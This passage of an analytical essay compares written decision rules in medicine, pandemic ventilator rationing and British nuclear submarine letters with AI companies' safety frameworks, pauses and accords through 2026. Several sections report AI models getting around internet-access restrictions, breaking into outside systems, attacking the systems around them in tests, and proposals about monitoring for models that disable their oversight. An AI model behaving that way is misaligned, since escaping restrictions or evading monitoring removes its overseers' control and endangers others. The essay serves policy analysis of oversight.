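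The 86% looks more impressive than it is, because the trial counted a death as a failure if the patient's wishes were unknown, even if she got the treatment she would have chosen. A program that consists largely of recording wishes was bound to do well on that measure. The two researchers who judged from the medical records whether doctors had followed patients' wishes also ran the program. Still, the choice of measure can't explain why relatives of the patients who died had much less stress, anxiety and depression if the patient had been offered planning.

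By 2021 some prominent specialists had given up on advance care planning. In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021) cite an overview of 80 earlier reviews that found no evidence that planning made patients more likely to get care that fit their goals. Five later trials they cite, with more than 15,000 patients in total, also found no meaningful benefit. The largest was in 360 nursing homes. Planning might also do harm, because during the COVID-19 pandemic overwhelmed hospitals made some treatment decisions from old documents instead of talking to patients or their proxies.

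Other doctors think this goes too far. Catholic Health World quotes one who would refine and expand planning instead of ending it, and GeriPal, a podcast on the care of older people, has covered both sides over several episodes. Part of the dispute is about what planning is for. One of the five trials, *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer*, had quality of life and symptoms as its main outcomes. A plan could spare a patient a ventilator she didn't want without improving either of these.

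Five large trials deserve more weight than 56 deaths in one hospital, so recording people's wishes probably does little by itself. The critics nonetheless agree with Fagerlin and Schneider that patients should instead name someone they trust. Proxies often guess wrong, but they can hear the actual diagnosis, ask the doctor questions and respond to something the patient never imagined.

### Who gets the ventilator?

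A rule for rationing ventilators is a closer parallel to a decision norm for AI than a living will is, in that it covers a whole community rather than one person's own treatment, and giving one patient a ventilator may deny it to another.

Several years before COVID-19, researchers in Maryland asked residents how hospitals should share out ventilators if a severe flu pandemic left them with too few. They held 15 half-day forums with more than 300 people, including health workers and members of the public. Participants gave their opinions before and after discussing six principles in small groups. Under these principles, hospitals could treat people in order of arrival, draw lots, or favor those most likely to survive the illness, those likely to live longest afterwards, those who had lived the fewest years so far, or those whose work would help save others.

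The principles can easily conflict. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of surviving with a ventilator but would probably live only five more years because of a heart condition. Another has a 60% chance and would probably live 30 more years. A hospital that wants to save the most lives should treat the first patient, but one that wants to save the most years of life should treat the second. Treating the second patient saves 18 expected years (0.6 × 30), compared with 4 for the first (0.8 × 5).

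Participants tended to prefer saving people who were likely to survive, in both the short and the long term, over drawing lots or treating people in order of arrival. But *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* reports that local history and location within Maryland led people to think about scarcity differently, and the team later repeated the exercise elsewhere in the country to look for regional differences. If people in one state differ this much about allocating ventilators, a forum in one country is a weak basis for a worldwide norm on AI.

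Maryland was unusual in consulting the public. *Including the public in pandemic planning* found that governments had mostly made their plans with little public input. *COVID-19*, a 2020 review of methods for allocating ventilators, warned that some methods might not reflect social values and might even be discriminatory.

By the spring of 2020 about half of the American states had published rules, and they differed a lot. New York's 2015 guidelines gave priority to patients with the best chance of surviving their current illness, did not count old age against anyone, and called for a lottery among patients with similar chances. The framework that followed the Maryland forums also included longer-term survival as a factor. Alabama's 2010 plan listed people with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia as unlikely candidates for a ventilator. Tennessee's plan excluded some people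 with advanced neuromuscular disease.

Disability-rights groups complained to the federal office that enforces civil rights law in health care, and several states changed their rules within months. Alabama withdrew its old plan in April 2020. Tennessee dropped its exclusion and made clear that hospitals shouldn't take away a ventilator that a disabled patient had brought from home. Utah stopped counting long-term life expectancy, which many disabled people had feared would put them last.

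Utah's change went against something the Maryland participants had favored. A forum can be representative and well informed and still approve a rule that mainly harms a minority, because most members don't expect it to harm them. The complaints gave that minority a way to object before anyone applied the rule to them. AI norms would need a similar way to object, for instance if a majority in rich countries accepted a risk whose benefits would mostly stay there. But publishing a rule early may not be enough. Alabama's plan was ten years old by the time of the complaint, and most people had no reason to read it until a shortage was imminent.

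Hospitals rarely used the rules in full. New York never formally activated its guidelines, even when its hospitals were close to running out of ventilators in the spring of 2020. The hospitals found more machines, converted other equipment and stretched their staff. Arizona activated its emergency standards that summer, and Idaho did so statewide in September 2021, but open, rule-based rationing of ventilators seems to have been rare. Finding more machines was better than rationing them, but officials also had a strong reason to avoid announcing that doctors might now deny people life support. Without an announcement, doctors had no clear authority to use the rules, and some had to improvise even though their state had a plan.

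### Orders that nobody else has read

Britain always has a submarine at sea armed with nuclear missiles. If an attack destroyed the government, the submarine's commander would have nobody to ask for orders. Since the early 1970s, according to The Independent, each of the country's nuclear-armed submarines has therefore carried a handwritten letter of instructions from the prime minister. Military and civil service chiefs brief each new prime minister on what a Trident missile can do. The prime minister, left alone, then writes the same letter four times, once for each submarine. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

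The options reportedly include retaliating, joining the forces of the United States "if it is still there", sailing to Australia, and using one's own judgment. In 2026 a journalist tried to confirm this list through freedom-of-information requests. The Ministry of Defence had no information on the options (Pashby, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*). The Cabinet Office had some but refused to release it on national security grounds (Pashby, 2026, *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds*).

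The prime minister's letters easily meet two of Fagerlin and Schneider's conditions. Somebody always writes them, and they are already on board when a commander needs them. The procedure for opening them also used to be clear, and it didn't require a commander to interpret a phrase like "hopelessly ill". In 1983, if there had been an evident nuclear attack on Britain, or if all British naval communications had been silent for four hours, a submarine commander first had to open a separate letter from the head of the fleet, which set out when to open the prime minister's.

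The orders themselves may still be poor. The prime minister who writes them may have been in office for only a few hours and can't ask a general or an ethicist what a draft has missed. A commander who finds a sentence ambiguous can't ask the prime minister what it means. The Arms Control Association's *How Will the Labour Party Shape UK Nuclear Weapons Policy?* calls on Britain at least to explain what legal advice prime ministers get when they write. Nobody can learn from the earlier letters either. When Andy Burnham became Britain's sixth new prime minister in ten years in July 2026, he couldn't read what any of his predecessors had decided.

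The letters are kept secret so that an enemy can't rule out retaliation, whatever they contain. A prime minister could therefore order the commander not to fire without weakening the deterrent. An AI norm, however, needs to be public, because a secret policy on when to stop training could guide the staff who had read it but would give nobody else a reason to slow down.

No commander has ever had to act on one of the letters, so there is no evidence about whether a commander would obey one. The absence of a disaster therefore doesn't show that the letters are a success. *The bomber will always get through* (2024), a post on the British defense blog Thin Pinstriped Line, calls them arguably far less important than people assume.

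### What carries over to AI

Written instructions worked best when someone was responsible for bringing them to the decision-maker. In Melbourne, staff put each patient's wishes where doctors would see them, while many ordinary living wills never reached the hospital. A public statement about AI risk could likewise fail to reach a board discussing a release. A company could require a named person to bring the relevant norms to that meeting, and the board to record its reasons for any departure from them. The medical evidence suggests that these steps may matter more than better drafting.

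How a norm was triggered also made a large difference. Living wills and ventilator rules often had no effect because someone first had to admit that the dire situation they were written for had arrived, while the submarine commander of 1983 only had to notice four hours of silence. An AI norm that applies when a model becomes "dangerous" requires developers to call their own model dangerous. The norm would be safer if it applied when a model passes a specified test or when its training reaches a certain size.

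No one can write triggers for every situation, which is why so many doctors favor proxies. An AI norm could similarly name someone to interpret it in unforeseen cases. That person should be able to see the actual evidence and question the company's staff, and should know what the public has said about risk in general. Research on proxies suggests that someone relying only on their own impression of people would often guess wrong about what those people want.

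Medicine had far more cases to study than AI does. Researchers could compare thousands of patients who had living wills with thousands who didn't, which is how they discovered that the wills were failing. Even the small Melbourne trial needed 22 deaths in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 65% in the share of patients whose wishes doctors knew and followed. If five leading AI companies each made two comparable decisions a year, it would take more than four years to collect 44 cases, and by then the technology would have changed a great deal. Companies could instead rehearse by giving their boards invented test results and seeing whether anyone consults the norm, how people interpret it and how long they take. A rehearsal would leave out most of the pressure of a real release, but it could expose an ambiguous clause before a real decision depended on it.

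Doctors also have less reason to disobey than AI companies do. A doctor who respects a patient's refusal of treatment usually loses nothing, and doctors in Melbourne followed nearly all the wishes they knew about. A company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Telling executives what people want could therefore change less than telling doctors did, and the Melbourne result gives little reason to think that companies in close competition would follow a norm that carries no penalty.

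The facts are also harder to establish with AI. Doctors disagree about how long a patient will live, but they can examine her, and they have seen many others with the same disease. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and eight weeks of debate in 2023 barely narrowed the gap between skeptics and worried specialists. Two board members could sincerely disagree about whether a norm applied, so someone would need the authority to decide.

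## Have AI companies kept to what they wrote down?

A company can easily keep a written rule until it conflicts with something the company wants to do. For years, the rules AI companies wrote for themselves were about models nobody had built yet. By 2026 some of those models existed, and the companies had to follow the rules, change them or argue about what they meant.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

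OpenAI's oldest commitment of this kind is in its 2018 Charter. The company worried that the final stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. According to the Charter, a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

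This exit condition is generous, but it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is value-aligned and who is ahead. Suppose OpenAI's leaders gave Anthropic a 55% chance of reaching AGI within two years and themselves 60%. Anthropic would meet the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could reply that it was closer itself, so the promise applies clearly only when OpenAI admits it is behind.

OpenAI is still competing with all its main rivals. It hasn't announced that any of them meets the Charter's condition, and nobody outside the company can show that one does. It came closer to the spirit of the promise in September 2026, when Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be hard to reach. A joint pause would also require less of OpenAI than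 the Charter does, because every company would keep its competitive position.

In July 2023, OpenAI made a promise that was easier to check. It said it would give a new team working on the control of superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything near that share. OpenAI had already disbanded the team.

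### Two versions of the Preparedness Framework

Under the first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could keep developing it only if it scored "high" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced those rules in April 2025. It removed the low and medium levels, and required safeguards before OpenAI released a model rated High and while it developed one rated Critical. It counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

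The new version of OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if, for example, it lets OpenAI advance by one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other company policies, so a model could no longer cross a threshold by being persuasive.

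OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company had neither a Critical standard nor a Critical model, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had such a model.

The Safety Advisory Group still only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High cyber threshold vague and said it was unclear how much assurance would be enough.

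OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information that supports this.

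The last condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could drop to 85% and still be more careful than the rival, although 15 times as many attempts would succeed on its model. Only the condition about overall risk offers real protection, and a company could argue that it meets that condition because attackers would otherwise use the rival's model. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by the quality of its safeguards rather than by this clause.

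### What "halt" meant in August 2026

The halt rule had its first real test in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It brought in stricter security requirements and paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them, while other work on the model continued.

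On 18 August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company said it would extend the framework. It restarted the run ten days later. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical, and on 3 September it released the model. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

If "halt further development" means stopping all work, OpenAI didn't do it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, which is milder than the framework's own wording. OpenAI could answer that in August it hadn't yet decided that Astra was Critical, and that the halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards, which its new security requirements did. The second argument depends on whether a set of controls for one model counts as a standard.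 In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI described Astra's controls and tests at length but gave no general standard for Critical models. It's hard to call this a clear breach, because OpenAI wrote the rule and also decided when it applied and what satisfied it.

OpenAI deserves some credit for finding that Astra reached Critical. It had a strong incentive to find that Astra fell just short, but it used almost exactly the threshold it had written in 2025. The delay was also expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

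The evidence for Astra's safety was mixed. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Classifiers and monitoring would catch some of the requests Astra didn't refuse, but OpenAI didn't say how many could get through before it would stop calling the risk "sufficiently minimized". Another test tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of solving their assigned task. Astra never tried to attack them, while its predecessor, tested without its usual safeguards, tried 56% of the time.

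OpenAI's conduct before the July incident is harder to defend. Constantin reports that the company wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. The framework required strong safeguards against misbehavior for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability. A test of hacking skill may not count as large-scale use, so OpenAI may have followed the framework's wording without guarding against the danger it was meant to address. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says that *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, a lack of foresight was only part of the problem.

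### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training environments got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, but it still stopped training and evaluating its newest models, as well as all use of them with tools. It said it would start a new training run instead of resuming the one in which the incident occurred. The pause covered only internal work, so customers could still use ChatGPT.

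KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. The alert came quickly because of monitoring that OpenAI had made compulsory after July, so the company had turned at least one lesson into a rule that it followed.

Neither the decision to pause nor the condition for starting again depended on a capability threshold. The condition, in a statement that Beaumont quotes, was that OpenAI should be "confident that we have additional safeguards". A company can meet that condition whenever its leaders feel confident. When OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems explained that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. That is a sensible reason to delay, but nobody could have predicted it from the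 framework.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union and includes a process for approving changes. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

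Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI had a framework. The policy made "if-then" commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to bring in a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Each level covered both misuse of the model and theft of its weights. If Anthropic couldn't meet the requirements in time, the policy required it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

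Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. By the end of May 2026 it listed eight versions.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Ties safeguards to abilities, with a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs and splits the existing ones for AI research into two distinct levels |
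| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the security requirement for insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrites the policy around risk reports and public goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and says Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

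When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy, it admitted several shortfalls under version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, so they might have underestimated the model. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, and it seems to have been right about the three days. It disclosed the shortfalls voluntarily, but it then doubled the required interval between tests, which it had just missed, explaining that this would prevent rushed and lower-quality tests.

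Version 2.2 is a more awkward case, because Anthropic dropped part of a requirement just before it would have applied. The third safety level required the company to protect its models' weights against thieves, with an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exception to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, it released its first model under third-level safeguards. The company called the change minor, and it may have been, but theft by an employee is one of the more obvious ways to lose the weights.

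In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to define the fourth level before it trained a model that reached the third. In version 2.1, the company committed instead to reevaluating its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards. By February 2026, the fourth level was still largely undefined.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, one of its three reasons for the rewrite was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

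The same thing was happening with AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating this work, but conceded that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Anthropic says it generally handled doubtful cases this way, applying the safeguards without being sure they were necessary. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but a doubtful crossing is not persuasive.

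Anthropic's other reasons were political and practical. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than safety. A single company might be unable to provide some safeguards for more capable models, such as protecting their weights against the best-equipped state hackers, which the research group RAND describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

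The last point is honest, and the difficulties seem real, but they don't explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise to pause. Under Version 1.0, Anthropic would stop if it couldn't build the required safeguards, so it could have kept the promise however hard they were to build. The real objection was that stopping alone might do no good, which is roughly what Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine when the new version came out. If Anthropic stopped and less careful companies took over its customers and researchers, the world could end up less safe. Someone who accepts this argument should have had doubts about the promise in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors.

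Anthropic's rules allowed exceptions from the start. Version 1.0 let the company loosen them in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly, but only in consultation with governments. Version 2.0 allowed weaker safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, two and a half years after the first, made the behavior of rivals part of the main rule. As *Time* described it, Anthropic promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

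A promise to delay only when in the lead can fail even if every company makes and keeps it. If three companies are about level and each sincerely thinks another is slightly ahead, none has to delay.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced public risk reports and a roadmap. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a risk report explaining what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though none of Anthropic's models required this in February. The roadmap sets out safety goals, which the company describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and will grade itself on.

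By 2 April Anthropic had met two of the goals. It had written an internal report on its data policies and launched ambitious security research projects. Launching projects is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

Anthropic's new policy gives people more information about the company's risks but is less binding. An outsider probably learns more from a good risk report than from a statement that a model is at level three, but a report doesn't stop the company from doing anything.

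### Did staff oversell the policy?

After the change, some critics complained that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had defended such policies in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. A reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic had agreed to a pause and that only the date was undecided.

In Anthropic's defense, the policy always included a procedure for changing it, and the company says it always meant the policy to be a living document. Employees couldn't launch a model without meeting the policy's requirements, but the board could approve a different policy.

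That distinction matters less to people who gave something in return for the promise. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that rivals often copied the practice once they heard this. A promise to pause could bring in talented people years before the company had to keep it. Anyone who took a job, or stopped campaigning for a law, because they trusted that promise had reason to feel let down when the company withdrew it.

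### A delay that no rule required

Anthropic eventually slowed down. In August 2026, just before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models wouldn't need one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. During tests, Anthropic's models had reached outside systems without permission after someone mistakenly gave them internet access. According to 北京商报, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the setup of some training environments and paused nonessential training.

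On 30 November, Amodei announced the delay to the next model's main training. According to Lotz, he stressed that neither a security incident nor even a credible concern about one had prompted it. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". He evidently doesn't regard a delay of a month or more in one company's training as a pause of that kind.

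The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in capability research is meant to add a short pause to a cycle in which each model helps build the next. But training a large model takes months, and staff can spend the two weeks on safety tests they would need to run anyway, so the wait may slow Anthropic only a little.

The company's measures also include giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Amodei described the measures as first steps that he hopes to formalize over time. Until then, Anthropic can drop the wait without amending any policy. The November delay lasts longer and costs more, but it is even less of a rule because it covers only one model.

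Anthropic made one of its most costly delays after it had dropped its promise to make them, which is a little odd. Its leaders may be more cautious than their policy requires, which is better than being less cautious. But outsiders who want to predict what the company will do next year have to guess what its leaders are thinking.

### Google DeepMind and a scorecard

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for abilities that could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened these definitions in a September update and explained how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added another set of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. The company says it applies some protections as part of normal development, before a model reaches a critical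 level.

Google was also early to make its commitments conditional, warning in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its example and wrote safety frameworks within months. All three companies have since added exceptions or conditions about competitors, and they may have been following each other's example in this too.

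The main public dispute about Google's record concerns a report rather than a threshold. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual document describing its safety tests, then published the document some weeks later. That August, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking an international commitment on transparency. Google said it had kept its commitments. It had labeled the March version experimental, but millions of people can use an experimental model, so a promise about "release" does little to bind a company that can choose the label.

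In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the most detailed comparison of these documents so far. They based 65 criteria on established risk management principles from other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and how it governs that process. The twelve companies' frameworks they assessed scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%.

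Nearly all the companies had the same gaps. They generally didn't state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, say which AI abilities would make them pause development, or look systematically for unknown dangers. An absent stakeholder would most want to know the risk limit and the abilities that would trigger a pause.

There is reason to treat the scores with caution. Two of the evaluators, Campos and Papadatos, had also helped write the risk management framework that called on regulators to set the tolerable level of risk, so they were grading companies partly on how far the companies agreed with them. The evaluators also graded what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company could raise its score by promising to pause at a certain threshold and then delete the promise when a model reached it.

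### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

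1. Internal controls watch what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside does the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

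This structure would be familiar at most large banks. It could have helped at OpenAI, where a second team might have noticed before July that nobody was monitoring some of the test runs. The accord also covers training, which a rule about releases would not. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and if they manage it, that could matter more than the accord's text.

The accord sets no limit on risk and no exit condition. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to allow a 1-in-100 chance of disaster. The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David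 Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Two months is too short to tell whether the signatories are complying. Outsiders could fairly ask each company to name its outside auditor and the members of its board committee. The answers would quickly show whether the company has set up the last two layers at all.

### Broken or rewritten?

The companies have seldom been caught openly breaking their safety frameworks. When a framework became inconvenient, they usually changed it. The lapses Anthropic admitted were small. It is debatable whether OpenAI broke its framework with its partial halt in August or its failure to monitor the model that escaped. If the reporting is right, OpenAI seems to have plainly broken its promise of computing power for its safety team, but that promise was separate from its framework.

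Changing a rule openly is better than ignoring it. Both companies published their revisions and gave reasons, and some changes made the rules stricter. For example, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory, and Anthropic gave its trust new powers. Without revisions, both companies would still be following documents from 2023, when models could do little more than chat.

For people outside the company, though, a rewritten rule can be harder to deal with than a broken one. OpenAI and Anthropic both have channels for employees to report violations, but an employee can't report a violation of a rule that the company has already deleted. A breach is also embarrassing, while a company can present a rewrite as progress.

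Timing can help distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to escape a commitment. Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders eight days before the rule would have applied, which looks worse than if it had done so a year earlier. Version 3.0 is harder to judge because Anthropic made the change before it reached the levels it was worried about, and said so, but had begun to see that it was approaching them.

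Version 3.0 also took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. If any change that loosened a rule had to wait six months, the old promise to pause would have stayed in force until late August 2026. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and the public might have objected to dropping the promise.

The public had little chance to comment before the revisions. OpenAI writes that it draws on academic researchers, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government, and in August it said it intended to involve external organizations as its approach developed. Anthropic has consulted its board and its trust, and has published its reasoning. Both companies have asked large numbers of people how a chatbot should behave, but neither company's account of its revisions mentions asking ordinary people how much risk they would accept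 or when they would want the company to stop.

The public came closest to influencing the policy after version 3.0 was already in force. Readers pointed out that two passages were unclear, and five weeks later Anthropic rewrote them. One defined how much AI would have to speed up progress to cross the research threshold. Anthropic revised the other to make clear that it may pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, so the decision is still the company's.

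## Who should decide, and what would hold them to the rules?

Anthropic's policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and in August 2026 OpenAI decided for itself what its word "halt" required. Saunders's principles would involve other people in such decisions. But the principles would change little unless someone could make companies follow them.

### Who should take part

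Saunders wants decision-makers to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority they can get. When a risk faces the whole world, he would ideally involve people outside the United States. He would also try to measure public opinion, because a government can't represent its people's views on a question they have never had a chance to debate. He accepts that widening the consultation has to stop somewhere, for example when a wider process would take too long, help an enemy or add little legitimacy. A company that stops consulting should be able to say which of these reasons applied.

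At a minimum, he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part. Where staff own shares in the company, that rules out nearly everyone who works there, including the safety team. A company could set up a panel to review large training runs and releases. Most of its members would own no stock in any AI company and would agree not to work for one for two years after serving. Such members would be hard to find, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them.

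One reader of the essay liked the principle but doubted that a broader audience is a better one, because large groups are often confused and a company that answers to one may end up following the lowest common denominator of its members' values. The reader quoted an argument that when an organization tries to be accountable to "the public", each misunderstood statement leads it to say less, which causes more misunderstanding, until only its press office speaks. On this view, the organization would do better to pick a small group to watch it closely, such as auditors or a nonprofit board, and let everyone else see how that group works.

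Saunders replied that this part of his essay was under-defined and that he had become less optimistic about it. He still asked whether a company was trying at all, however cautiously, to involve more people in its decisions. One could combine the two views by having the public help set limits in advance, when there is time for a citizens' assembly, and having a small group apply them. But somebody has to choose the group, and if a company did, it could pick people who already agreed with it.

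### The petition that Truman never saw

In the summer of 1945, the physicist Leo Szilárd and other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition to President Truman. It asked him to give Japan the terms of surrender and a chance to accept them before using an atomic bomb. According to Saunders, the petition never made it up the chain of command. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law.

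Truman might well have used the bomb anyway. But the objection had to pass through people who disagreed with it, any of whom could stop it. An AI company could avoid this by sending written staff objections directly to the board and an outside evaluator, who would both have to acknowledge them within a week. If no acknowledgment came, the employee who objected would at least know something had gone wrong.

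Szilárd had much more influence at the start. In 1939, he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible, which helped start the American project. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. AI researchers also have the most influence early, because a company needs them most while it is still building the system. They would do better to negotiate for a say before a training run than to petition after it.

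### When to leave a race

Saunders suggests that a racing company could stop if it had a comfortable lead, or if it or its rival changed in a way that made it less important who won. He thinks it could then stop making its models more capable and work on products and reliability instead. This would be much easier for a company to accept than a full shutdown because it would still have something to sell.

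A company can't apply such conditions without knowing how its rivals are doing. Saunders warns against racing a rival that is less of a threat than it seems, as the Allies may have done for a while with the atomic bomb. Germany turned out not to be close to building one, and the Allies could possibly have found that out sooner. A competitor just behind you may have got there by copying you, in which case it won't necessarily overtake you if you slow down. Saunders also wants people to track which data centers China is actually building, rather than rely on rough estimates of how many it could build.

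He also wants to compare the harm of a rival's victory with the danger of the race. He fears an authoritarian state with dangerous AI, but he is more afraid that both sides will cut corners. And he wants serious attempts at alternatives:

- Negotiation costs little compared with racing, and it is certain to fail if nobody tries it.
- The United States could speed up immigration for AI researchers. It built the bomb partly because so many of the scientists who could do it preferred to live there.
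- Companies could compete on the safety and reliability of their models.
- Governments could sabotage a reckless project, as the Stuxnet computer attack did to Iran's nuclear program. Saunders doesn't condone this today, and would leave it to governments in any case.

Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic ever ceases to believe in safe AI includes no test for whether that has happened. A company could instead promise that if outside evaluators find that a model tries to disable its monitoring in more than 1 in 10,000 trials, and the company hasn't fixed this within 60 days, it will train nothing more capable until it has. Anyone who can see the results would then know on day 61 whether the company has to stop.

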